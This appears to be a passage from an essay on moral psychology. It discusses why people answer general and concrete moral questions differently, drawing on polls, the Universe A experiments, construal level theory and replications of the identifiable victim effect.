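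McVeigh was a much worse offender than most murderers, and most of the offenders in the Ohio survey were presumably less frightening than the ones people had in mind when they endorsed the law. The direction of the gap therefore depends on which cases the researcher picks. A national survey for the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1997) shows how the choice of cases can affect how harsh people appear, even when everyone answers the same kind of question. Each respondent sentenced 42 offenders described in a booklet, and the sentences depended mostly on the crime and the offender's previous record. About 42 percent of the booklets included a kidnapping in which the victim died, the most serious crime in the study. People who received one of those booklets would probably have given higher sentences on average than other respondents, even if they were no more punitive.

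### Disliking government and liking its programmes

In Free and Cantril's 1964 polls, reported in *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), at least 15 percent of respondents must have held conservative general views and also supported liberal programmes. The general statements included complaints that the federal government interfered too much in local affairs and had gone too far in regulating business. The programme questions covered policies such as federal aid to schools and medical care for the elderly.

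As with the three-strikes law, people may have had an unrepresentative example in mind when they answered the general question. The word "government" may make people think of an official who loses their form, and few think of services such as drainage. The General Social Survey shows a similar effect between two general questions. Far more Americans say the country spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say it spends too little on "welfare", probably because the two terms make them think of different recipients.

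Another possible explanation is that people support each programme but object to the total cost. Suppose ten programmes each cost a household $300 a year, and Ruth thinks each is worth the money. If a pollster asks about them one at a time, she will support all ten, but she may still think $3,000 is too much in total and say that government is too big. Her answers are consistent, and she need not have pictured anything misleading. The pollster could test this explanation by asking her to set the whole budget. If she keeps nearly everything and accepts the bill, her complaint about big government must be about something other than the total.

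In their 2012 book *Ideology in America*, Ellis and Stimson suggest another reason, at least for people who call themselves conservative. Many of them associate the word with things they like outside politics, such as being religious or living in a traditional way, and may not be using it to describe their views on government at all.

### Imagining a typical example

All these patterns could come partly from how people answer general questions. They may picture a typical instance and judge that, much as Huemer says they do when they overgeneralize. Their answer will then differ from their verdicts on a researcher's cases whenever those cases differ from the one they pictured.

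Suppose a three-strikes law would apply to 100 offenders, 20 of them violent and the rest mostly burglars and small drug dealers. Carl would give life sentences only to the violent ones. When a pollster asks about the law, Carl thinks of a man who has committed three rapes and says he is in favour. When the pollster describes offenders chosen at random from the 100, Carl gives one in five of them life. If 88 percent of people were like Carl and the rest never chose life, the poll would find 88 percent support for the law and life sentences about 18 percent of the time. The example shows that people can produce a very large gap without changing their values. But the figure of 20 violent offenders is invented, so its fit with the Ohio results proves nothing about Ohio.

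The same reasoning explains the direction of the gap in the other cases. If people picture somebody like themselves when they endorse free speech, they will support it less when asked about a Communist. They will also be harsher when asked about McVeigh if they picture an ordinary murderer when answering a general question about the death penalty.

Social psychologists have some evidence that people do judge groups in this way. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Diane Mackie asked Princeton students for their opinions of two of the university's eating clubs, and later whether they would like to work with a particular member. Students' opinions of the club predicted their answers better when that person matched their picture of a typical member. In later experiments, Lord, Lepper and colleagues asked people on two occasions to name the member of a group who came to mind. People who named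 somebody different the second time had changed their attitude to the group more than those who named the same person.

In the 1980s, the Canadian criminologists Anthony Doob and Julian Roberts found something similar in views on punishment. Most Canadians thought sentences were too lenient, but many of them were thinking of violent offenders, who make up a small share of the people courts sentence. Doob and Roberts also gave some people a newspaper report of a real sentence and others a summary based on court documents. Sixty-three percent of those who read the newspaper report thought the sentence was too lenient, compared with 19 percent of those who read the summary.

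News coverage may help explain why people picture the worst offenders. In a paper arguing against three-strikes laws, the Open Society Foundations report that American homicides fell by 33 percent between 1990 and 1998, while the main television networks' evening coverage of them rose by 473 percent. In 1994, when California passed its law, 73 percent of the public thought crime was rising. Someone who learned about crime from the evening news would have had more examples of murder than of burglary to draw on when a pollster asked about three strikes, though these figures don't show what anyone imagined.

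### How the explanation could be wrong

This explanation is suspect because a researcher can fit it to any result by guessing afterwards what example people had imagined. If support for free speech had risen when people were asked about Communists, a researcher could have said that they had been picturing Nazis when asked about the general principle. To test the explanation properly, a researcher has to find out first what people picture and only then look at their verdicts.

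She could ask supporters of a three-strikes law what sort of offender they had in mind. If the explanation is right, those who imagined a rapist should support the law more than those who imagined a burglar, and should choose a life sentence for a described rapist. If it made no difference whom people imagined, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. She could also tell a random half of the sample which crimes the law would cover before asking the general question. Support in that half should then fall towards what people choose for individual offenders. If it stayed at 88 percent, the defence of fixed rules would be much stronger, because people would be supporting the law with a realistic idea of its effects.

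Existing surveys of free speech give mixed results on a similar test. McClosky's general statement explicitly covered every speaker, "no matter what their views might be", and 89 percent still agreed. If they were thinking only of agreeable speakers, they were ignoring the question. But in a survey of 2,500 Americans by FIRE (2022), a group that campaigns for free speech, only 52 percent agreed that free speech should protect all viewpoints, "even those considered hateful", and 18 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Perhaps people don't think of a particular kind of speech unless the question mentions it, and "no matter what" doesn't mention any. However, the two surveys are more than sixty years apart, and Americans may have become more worried about hateful speech. Giving each wording to a random half of the same sample could settle this.

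The general answer can still be useful even if the explanation is right. Carl's support for the law is good evidence of what he wants for men who have committed three rapes, but very little evidence of what he wants for burglars. A pollster can find this out just by asking him whom he was thinking of.

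## Why do abstract and concrete questions draw different moral judgments?

Asking Carl whom he was picturing when he backed the three-strikes law wouldn't show whether that picture caused his answer. Experiments are better at isolating causes. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to answer either a general moral question or a question about a particular instance of it, and find that the two groups judge differently. This difference is called the abstract/concrete effect. Researchers disagree about why it happens, partly because the two questions usually differ in more than how concrete they are.

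### Bill and Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John has French fries for lunch, his decision was inevitable. Human decisions are an exception in Universe B, so Mary has fries but could have chosen something else. Over 90 percent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

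One group then answered whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. In this group, 72 percent said Bill was fully morally responsible.

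These answers can't both be right, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, then Bill isn't. Each student answered only one of the questions, so the implied overlap, in which at least 58 percent would give both answers, is hypothetical.

The students who read about Bill may have forgotten which universe he lived in, so Nichols and Knobe wrote a shorter version, in which Bill stabs his family to death, and asked whether it was possible that he was fully responsible. Fifty percent said yes, down from 72 percent for the longer story. Asking only whether it was possible should have made it easier to say yes, so the fall suggests that the longer story had some effect of its own. The answers still differed clearly from those to the general question, although only 41 people took part in this comparison.

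A follow-up kept the questions concrete but varied the crime. Some students read about a man who stalks and rapes a stranger, others about a man who cheats on his taxes. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, give the percentages, which fit between the earlier results:

| Question about Universe A | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Can anyone be fully responsible? | 14% |
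| Can the tax cheat be fully responsible? | 23% |
| Can Bill be fully responsible for stabbing his family? | 50% |
| Can the rapist be fully responsible? | 64% |
| Is Bill fully responsible for burning his family? | 72% |

When the same two criminals lived in Universe B, most people thought either of them could be fully responsible.

### Singers, jugglers and genetic luck

In a second well-known experiment, reported in *Is Desert in the Details?*, Freiman and Nichols asked whether people deserve extra money that they owe to their genes. One group had to suppose that some people earn more than others "solely because they have genetic advantages". Another group read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be jazz singers and practise equally hard. Beth's genes gave her a better voice, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. A third group read a similar story about two jugglers, one of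 whom has better hand-eye coordination.

People rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint:

| Version | They deserve the extra money | It is fair that they get it |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Singers | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| Jugglers | 4.86 | 5.50 |

Each comparison between the general question and one of the stories involved about 32 people. The result is awkward for political philosophers such as Rawls, who thought that nobody deserves to do better because of natural talent. Many philosophers regard his view as common sense, but people agreed with it only when asked the general question, not when judging Beth. Freiman and Nichols suggest that philosophers and the public may disagree about desert because philosophers more often think about it in general terms.

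### Anger and disgust

Nichols and Knobe suspect that most people hold a theory that implies nobody in Universe A is responsible, but that Bill's crime upsets them too much to apply it. Other research shows that emotion can affect blame. In a 1998 experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, some people watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager and others watched a film of abstract shapes. Both groups then judged careless behaviour in unrelated stories, and those who had seen the bully held the careless people more responsible.

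The tax cheat is good evidence for this explanation. He is as much a particular person as the rapist, but he presumably makes people less angry, and participants answered almost as they did in the general version. However, rape is also a much worse crime than tax fraud, and Nichols and Knobe did not report measuring anyone's emotions. A 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues also raises doubts. In their story, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature to work out that a man named Jeremy will rob a bank, twenty years before he is born. Jeremy later robs the bank, and 83 percent of participants blamed him, though a bank robbery is much less upsetting than the murder of a family. Some of them may not have realised that his decision was inevitable, because the story was about predicting it rather than causing it.

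Florian Cova and colleagues tested this explanation based on emotion in 2012 on patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. If anger makes people blame Bill, these patients should blame him less. According to Mandelbaum and Ripley, the patients answered Nichols and Knobe's questions no differently from healthy people. A study of patients could easily miss a small difference, but this result makes it hard to believe that emotion explains most of the effect.

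In *Moral responsibility and free will*, a meta-analysis of the available experiments, Feltz and Cova (2014) also concluded that beliefs about free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions". In *Calling for unpublished studies about free will, moral responsibility, and affect*, Feltz asked for studies that described a determined universe, asked about freedom or responsibility, and varied how emotional the question was. The meta-analysis therefore counts against emotion as the main cause of Nichols and Knobe's result. It doesn't show that general and concrete questions get the same answers, because a question can be concrete without being upsetting.

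Averages can also hide differences between people. Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, combined studies of personality and found that extraverts were more likely than others to think that someone in a determined universe could be free. The relationship was strongest (.22) for emotional acts such as murder. It was weaker (.09), and might have been zero, for unemotional questions such as whether free will is compatible with determinism. Emotional cases may therefore affect some people much more than others, though the unemotional questions were also more general.

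### Two ways of thinking

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed in 2008 that people think about general and concrete questions in different ways. He compared this to the difference between remembering a fact, such as the capital of France, in something like a sentence and remembering a birthday party as an experience. On his view, a general question makes people apply a rule, such as "nobody is responsible for an act that was bound to happen", whereas Bill's story makes them imagine a scene. This would explain why people judge the jazz singers differently from genetic luck in general, even though the singers' story is unlikely to make anyone angry.

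Sinnott-Armstrong tried to show the effect outside morality. He told participants that people sometimes believe things, such as a politician's claims about the economy, for no good reason. He then asked one group whether a person can know that a claim is correct without being able to give any good reason for it. He asked the other group whether you can know that the woman you believe to be your mother is your mother if you can't give any good reason. Significantly more people said yes to the question about the mother.

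Mandelbaum and Ripley object that this question is personal and rather disturbing, because it can make people wonder whether they were switched at birth. They expect the difference would disappear if the question were about knowing that something is a chair. Participants who got the general question may also have kept thinking about the politician, which would make them more likely to say no.

A greater difficulty is that making a question concrete sometimes changes little. The tax cheat is one example, and a 2007 study by Nahmias and colleagues provides another. It described a deterministic world called Erta. Participants thought an Ertan who killed his wife to marry his lover was significantly more responsible than Ertans in general. They rated an Ertan who gave a large sum to an orphanage only slightly higher, and the difference was not significant. If people switched to another way of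 thinking whenever they heard about a particular person, the donor should have received much higher ratings too. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that people imagine a murder more vividly than a donation, but then the difference would come from vividness rather than from having a particular person to judge.

### The belief that someone must be responsible

Mandelbaum and Ripley propose that people unconsciously believe that whenever a norm is broken, someone is responsible. A student who learns about Universe A concludes that nobody there is responsible for anything, and she gives that answer to the general question because it mentions no wrongdoing. When she reads about Bill, she also thinks that somebody must be responsible for the murders. Holding both thoughts is uncomfortable, a state psychologists call cognitive dissonance. She has assumed all her life that someone is responsible for every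 wrong and has probably spent little time thinking about determinism, so she resolves the conflict by giving up her conclusion about Universe A.

This explains the dementia patients' judgments, because a person can notice that murder breaks a norm without feeling much about it. It would also explain why people shout at a car that won't start but seldom credit a car with good intentions when it starts. Mandelbaum and Ripley count any departure from what people expect as a broken norm, so they predict that people will hold someone more responsible for an unusually good act than for an ordinary one. *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?* supports this prediction, finding that people ascribe more free will to morally good actions than to neutral ones. But it also finds that emotional responses, including a desire to reward the person, drove those judgments, which supports the rival explanation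 too.

The tax cheat is again a problem. Mandelbaum and Ripley say their theory predicts that people will hold both him and the rapist responsible, but the rapist more so, and they say Nichols and Knobe found this. In fact, only 23 percent thought the tax cheat could be fully responsible. Mandelbaum and Ripley explain the difference between the crimes by saying that rape provokes more emotion and therefore more dissonance. That may be true, but then emotion has much of the importance they had denied it.

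Beth's case is even harder for them to explain, because she has done nothing wrong. They could say that she breaks a norm by singing unusually well, since people don't expect it, but by that definition almost any interesting story includes a broken norm. Even then, the theory would explain why people think Beth is responsible for her singing, but not why they think she deserves more money than Amy.

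Mandelbaum and Ripley suggest timing people's answers. General questions create no dissonance to resolve, so people should answer them faster than concrete ones. Sinnott-Armstrong would expect the same result, because he thinks people apply a quick rule to general questions. Timing therefore could not separate the two theories. Varying the seriousness of the crime while measuring emotion would be more useful.

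### What else changed?

One objection to all these theories is that there may be no single effect to explain. Reuter (2012) argues in *The Abstract/Concrete Paradox in Moral Psychology* that the experiments have mixed up different phenomena and that the conflicts between people's judgments are only apparent.

In some studies, people probably judge the abstract and concrete cases differently because the abstract one doesn't tell them what was done. In a 2009 study, Felipe De Brigard, Mandelbaum and Ripley told people about Dennis, whose neurological condition makes him "behave in certain ways" in one version and has made him rape women in the other. People held him more responsible in the second version. But someone who read the first version could have been thinking of a nervous twitch, and might have answered differently if she had known the behaviour was rape.

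The two versions of the genetic luck experiment also differed in more than concreteness. Michael Giberson pointed out in a 2008 blog post that the general version mentions only a genetic advantage, while the concrete version also mentions a better performance. A person may reasonably think that better singing deserves more money, wherever the talent came from. Beth also practises hard, and her audiences choose to pay her, whereas the people in the general version might be earning money for doing nothing. Giberson bet that far fewer people would call the extra money fair if they heard about Amy and Beth and then answered the general question.

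The objection works less well for Bill. The general answer was that *nobody* in Universe A could be fully responsible, so no extra fact about Bill could make both answers right. The added details may explain why people contradict the general answer. The contradiction disappears only if the students didn't really mean "nobody", perhaps because they were thinking of people like John choosing his lunch.

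The best-controlled comparison comes from a 2005 experiment on punishment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein. Participants in groups of ten could keep some money or give it up to benefit the others. Those who gave it up could then pay to punish one of those who had kept theirs. They drew that person's number from an envelope, either before or after choosing the punishment, and never learned who it was. They chose harsher punishments when they drew the number first. The offence was the same either way, so a worse offence cannot explain the difference.

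People who drew first also reported more anger and blame, which is better evidence for the role of emotion than the story about tax fraud. The result resembles the identifiable victim effect, except that people become harsher rather than more generous. Mandelbaum and Ripley think that people who hadn't yet drawn a number were more aware of how many others had kept their money, and so were less sure that keeping it was wrong. They could test this by checking whether reminding people of the whole group after the draw makes them as lenient as those who chose the punishment first.

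### Judges

The abstract/concrete effect also appears in legal judgments, so it may have practical importance. Higher courts sometimes assess a law by working through a particular case and sometimes by considering the question in general. *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen, 2020) reports several experiments in which both lay people and professional judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions depending on which approach they had to use. The experiments covered constitutional principles as well as clear-cut rules, so vague language can't be the whole explanation.

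The research took place in Brazil, where judges are unusually willing to depart from a rule to do justice in a particular case. Judges with a stricter view of rules might be more consistent. Bystranowski and Rodríguez Hannikainen tested this in a two-country study, *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?* They found no significant differences from the earlier results, even among professionals, and concluded that the effect is robust in law. Their study makes it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Brazil, though legal culture could still make some difference.

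Matricardi, in *Verdadeiras exceções*, makes an objection like Reuter's, that the legal research fails to separate at least three phenomena that fit the definition of the effect. This matters because a judge who says that courts should reject late appeals, and then accepts one from a man whose lawyer died on the day of the deadline, may have stated a rule that needed an exception. An experimenter could test this by including the excuse in the general question and asking what courts should do when a lawyer dies before a deadline. If the judge still gave different answers, the missing exception could not explain the difference.

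### Does distance make people think abstractly?

More broadly, according to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, involve people unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen. A year before a friend's wedding, people think of it as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think mostly about what to wear and how to get there.

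If the theory is right, people might judge a distant case much as they judge a general principle. A 2008 study by Shaun Nichols and Adina Roskies seems to fit. They described a deterministic universe as either imaginary or our own, and participants held people in the imaginary universe less responsible. The theory would also imply that a pollster could make people sound more principled about a case by setting it in another country or ten years from now.

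Hundreds of published experiments support the theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. But a later reanalysis of the same data corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, and estimated that the direct effect was near zero.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, ran a much larger test, with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday activities, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for "locking a door". The researchers told some people to imagine doing these things tomorrow and others next year, and used similar instructions for the other kinds of distance. The results below are in standard deviations,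 a measure of how much scores typically vary. A positive number means that distance made people choose the abstract descriptions more often.

| Distance | New result | Original study |
|---|---|---|
| Next year rather than tomorrow | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A distant city rather than a nearby one | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| A friend's move that is unlikely rather than likely | 0.03 | none |
| A person unlike oneself rather than similar | −0.27 | none |

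Only the first result was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero. The difference was, on average, a third of an extra abstract answer on a list of 19 activities, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when Calderon and colleagues left out people who had misremembered the instructions. The result for people unlike oneself was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and participants described people similar to themselves more favourably. When the researchers allowed for this, the difference disappeared.

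The design is unlikely to explain the failure. Separate checks confirmed that people did find next year and the faraway city more distant. The two original studies had only 32 and 68 participants, and the researchers had avoided experiments that others had already failed to repeat. But they used a single questionnaire about everyday activities, so distance might still affect moral judgment in some other way. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies chosen at random, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate.

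These failures make construal level theory a poor explanation of the abstract/concrete effect, and a pollster has little reason to think that setting a case next year will make people judge it more like a principle. They don't cast doubt on the effect itself, because Nichols and Knobe changed the question rather than how distant the case was.

### Which answer to trust

If anger stops people from applying what they believe, we should trust their general answer about Universe A more than their verdict on Bill. But emotion may be part of how people normally recognise responsibility, in which case a general question leaves out something they need. Nichols and Knobe lean towards the first view. The dementia study and the meta-analysis make both views less convincing, because they suggest that emotion doesn't explain most of the difference between abstract and concrete answers.

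Freiman and Nichols offer an argument for trusting cases, and it doesn't depend on emotion. Many English speakers would probably accept the rule that a name must come before any pronoun that refers to the same person, but they would also accept "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair", which breaks it. A linguist would keep the sentence and reject the rule, because people are much better at using their language than at describing it. Similarly, everyday judgments of desert are mostly about particular people, so perhaps we should trust the verdict on Beth.

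The comparison with grammar is persuasive if the researcher wants to predict whom people will praise or pay, but less so if she wants to know which judgments they would stand by. People sometimes use a moral principle to correct their verdict on a case, whereas hardly anyone rejects a natural English sentence because it breaks a rule they have just made up.

Nichols and Knobe also gave 19 participants both questions, explained that the usual answers were inconsistent, and asked which answer they agreed with more. Ten chose the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine chose the judgment that Bill was responsible. The sample is too small to show how the public would divide, but it gives no sign that people consider either kind of answer more authoritative.

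In the singers' case, a researcher could use Kamm's method instead of choosing between the two answers. She would add the hard practice, the better singing and the willing audience to the general question one at a time. If the better singing raises people's ratings, they probably hold the principle that a good performance deserves a reward even when it depends on lucky genes. Neither of the original questions would have revealed that principle.

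## Does vivid detail distort a verdict or inform it?

Huemer cited the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one identified child than to many anonymous ones, as one example of how emotion affects judgments about particular situations. It is probably the best-known evidence that cases mislead because they are vivid, but it now looks much weaker than it did twenty years ago. And when a detail does change people's answers, they may have learned something relevant from it.

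### Individual and statistical lives

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that people feel "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe" when a known individual dies, but little of this when the death is statistical. In 1987 an eighteen-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, fell down a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that the same money, spent on preventive health care, might have saved hundreds of children.

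Jessica was very young and in immediate danger, and the news covered her rescue, so the response to her doesn't show that people care about identity as such. In 1997 Karen Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations of the effect and found strong support for only one: people respond to the proportion of a group they can save. Ten deaths seem much worse in a village of 200 than in a country of millions. Jessica was the only victim in her group, so rescuing her meant saving the whole group.

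Small and Loewenstein therefore looked for a way to identify a victim without saying anything about her. They gave students $10 each, and half of the students lost theirs by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, whose number he drew from a bag. Some students drew the number before deciding how much to give and others afterwards, as in Small and Loewenstein's later experiment on punishment. They never learned whose number it was. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

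A second experiment used a real charity. In Pittsburgh, 234 people who had just earned $5 read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which was going to build a house for one of four needy families. People gave $2.93 on average when they read that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when they read that it would choose later. Neither version of the letter identified the family.

The design is clever because donors in both conditions knew the same facts about the people they might help. But if the timing of the choice made no difference, chance would produce results this strong about 2 percent of the time in the first experiment and 5 percent in the second. The first result is also weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers gave whole groups of students the same instructions, so there were fewer independent comparisons than students. The experiments also don't explain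 the effect. When Small and Loewenstein showed the two letters to another set of students, both halves reported about the same sympathy for the family.

### Telling donors about the bias

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about a little girl and saw her photograph, while others read statistics about hunger in several African countries. Half of each group had first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, with Jessica as the example. A later experiment left out the lesson and added a third group, who read about the girl and the statistics together.

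| What donors read about | Average gift, no lesson | Average gift after the lesson | Average gift in the later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Both | – | – | $1.43 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave the girl less. Seeing the statistics beside her story had much the same effect. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic gave the girl less than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither task changed what people gave in response to statistics.

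Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, so the research can show only that people care inconsistently, not that they give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. Someone who prefers principles might go further and say that the donors corrected a mistake once they stopped to think. But a donor who noticed the inconsistency could just as well have given more to statistical victims, and few seem to have done so. Perhaps the lesson led them to distrust their sympathy without giving them another reason to help.

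More thought does not always make people less generous. In a 2002 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people decided how much help to give AIDS patients, some of whom they blamed for their illness. Liberals who could concentrate were as generous to the patients they blamed as to the others, but liberals whom the researchers had distracted were less generous to the patients they blamed.

The two appeals differed in scale as well as in whether they identified a victim. A donor may think that $2 will feed one girl for a while but make no difference to three million children. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this belief about what the money will do could explain some of the difference in donations.

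Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, asked people to contribute to treatment for one sick child or for a group of eight, with or without identifying details such as names and a picture. The details considerably increased contributions to the single child but had essentially no effect on contributions to the group. In other work the same year, Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to one identified child than to a group when they saw only one of the two appeals, but similar amounts when they could give to either or both. So people might not defend, or even act on, a preference for the single child when they can see the alternative.

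### The effect in later research

In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was .05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Gifts in the first experiment with the lesson had a standard deviation of about $2, so an effect of that size would have raised the average gift by roughly 20 cents. The difference found in that experiment was $1.66.

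Lee and Feeley also examined when the effect appears. The correlation was .10 in studies with a single identified victim and −.09 in studies with an identified group. They describe the effect as reliable mainly when the appeal is for money and shows a photograph of a child who is not to blame for being poor. Most of that description is tentative, because only the number of identified victims made a clear difference. Studies with a photograph, for example, averaged .07 and those without averaged .01, but chance could easily produce a gap that size.

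Lee and Feeley saw little sign of publication bias, but Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with a method designed to correct for it and estimated an average correlation of .002. One of the largest studies in the set, with 12,802 participants, had found .004. Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication of the Save the Children research, using hypothetical donations, and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, reports that identification explained .000 of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of .003. If people don't favour identifiable victims in the first place, the result about the lesson is doubtful too.

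The .002 estimate is an average over several statistical models, some of which assume that the effect is exactly zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that a near-zero estimate from this method is not, by itself, evidence that an effect doesn't exist. But Maier and colleagues also calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, so a reader who started at even odds should give the effect about a 6 percent chance. With that probability, an average of .002 implies a correlation of about .03 if the effect does exist, which is still tiny.

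Kogut and Ritov's finding has fared no better. In 2024 Majumder, Feldman and two colleagues reported a replication with 1,835 Americans, who imagined having $5 to give to one sick child or to eight. Names, ages and photographs made no difference to what people offered, whether there was one child or a group, though many participants offered the full $5, which could have hidden a small effect. People did respond to what a description said about the children, offering about a fifth of a standard deviation less to children described as Russian than to children they knew nothing about.

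On average, identifying a victim therefore seems to increase giving by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and may not increase it at all. But both replications used imaginary money, and people may feel differently about a real $5 note, although the reanalysis included studies of real donations. Also, nobody in these later projects repeated the experiments with the numbered bag and the Habitat letter, and Lee and Feeley left them out of their average.

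Huemer's argument needs a better example. Even a large effect would not have helped him much, because decisions about how much to give a named girl or three million children are both verdicts about a particular appeal. A donor who gives more to the girl may be making a mistake, but nobody has asked her for a principle. To find out whether principles are less vulnerable, a researcher would have to ask people how much one child's life should count compared with another's, then see whether they stood by their answer.

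### Numbness to large numbers

Slovic thinks people's responses to statistics are often less trustworthy than their responses to vivid cases. On his account, feeling is strongest for a single victim, weakens when there are two, and collapses when the victims are presented as a number. He calls this psychic numbing. If he is right, a person who gives little to three million hungry children has failed to grasp what three million means, rather than calmly judged that the children matter little. Showing her one child's face instead of the number may bring her response closer to her own values.

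In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who had drowned. Hundreds of thousands of people had already died in the war. Many readers who had paid little attention to the death toll suddenly seemed to care, though they knew no more about the scale of the war than before. Their earlier indifference probably didn't show what they really thought of Syrian lives. But their concern soon faded, and a photograph can only help victims who happen to be photographed.

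Researchers disagree about whether compassion collapses as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, concludes that larger groups of victims get less help. In Majumder's replication, however, people felt as much distress for eight sick children as for one and offered about $3 in both cases. They had also read that the treatment would cost $500,000 whether it saved one child or eight, so saving eight cost far less per child. A person who cares about every child equally should presumably have been more eager to help the eight, but the $5 limit meant that anyone willing to give the full amount for one child could not give more for eight.

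Insensitivity to numbers also affects surveys of principles. If one pollster asks how much a government should spend to prevent 1,000 deaths a year and another asks about 10,000, the answers may hardly differ. Neither question shows a victim's face, so vividness can't be the cause. Putting both numbers in one question would at least make the difference hard to miss.

### Do we owe more to identified people?

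Utilitarians think a life is worth the same whether or not anyone knows whose it is, so money should go where it saves the most lives. But some philosophers think, for reasons other than sympathy, that we have stronger duties to people whose danger is known.

Suppose a mining company can spend $1 million either on rescuing Tom, who is trapped underground and will otherwise die, or on safety equipment for 10,000 other miners. The equipment would lower each miner's risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, saving two lives on average. Some contractualists, who ask what each affected person could reasonably object to, would rescue Tom because his complaint is stronger than that of any other miner. Without the rescue he would lose his life, whereas without the equipment each of the others would lose only a 1 in 5,000 improvement in the chance of survival.

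One reply is that two of the others will probably die, and they will lose as much as Tom would, whether or not we know their names yet. Another is that if the miners had chosen a policy before anyone was trapped, each of them would have had reason to prefer the equipment, because it would have improved their own chances of survival more. This resembles Rawls's reasoning about choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who accepts this argument may still find it very hard to tell Tom that nobody is coming.

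I think many people would rescue him, and their verdict could follow from a principle about concentrated risks that they would state and defend if asked. If so, it would be wrong to treat their sympathy as a distortion. But the principle doesn't justify all the experimental results. In the study with the numbered bag, the recipient had already lost the money in both conditions, so drawing the number early gave no one a stronger claim.

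### What a bare scenario leaves out

A short description can mislead people by leaving out too much. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) compared imagined and real choices between money and another person's pain. In the real version, each of 20 participants received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or stop an electric shock to another volunteer. A random multiplier at the end could turn whatever they had left into as much as £200. Before the rounds began, participants met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock. The volunteer was working with the researchers and the videos of the shocks were recordings, but the participants believed both were genuine.

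They kept £12.52 of the £20 on average. Another 26 people, who read a brief description and imagined taking part, kept £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent wrongly predicted that participants would do less harm when the choice was real.

Some of this gap probably comes from how FeldmanHall and colleagues asked the question. In the written version, they asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The reported average and spread are exactly what one would get if two of the 26 people had kept all the money and the other 24 had kept none. In the real version, participants could compromise by paying 50p a round to weaken the shocks, which would have left them with £10.

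The follow-up experiments are better evidence about detail. FeldmanHall and colleagues tested a longer description, then a computer version in which people made all 20 decisions, and finally a version in which people also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock. The money and shocks at stake were imaginary throughout. People kept more money at each step, and by the last they kept about as much as people in the real experiment. Imaginary money had about the same effect as real money once people knew enough about the situation, although FeldmanHall and colleagues had suggested that "money on the table" explained the real choices.

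The last two versions used the same 20 decisions and differed only in the meeting and the sample shock. One might have expected both to make people kinder, but people who had felt the shock may have learned that it was milder than they had imagined. If so, the detail informed them. This explanation is a guess, since the groups had only 18 and 15 people.

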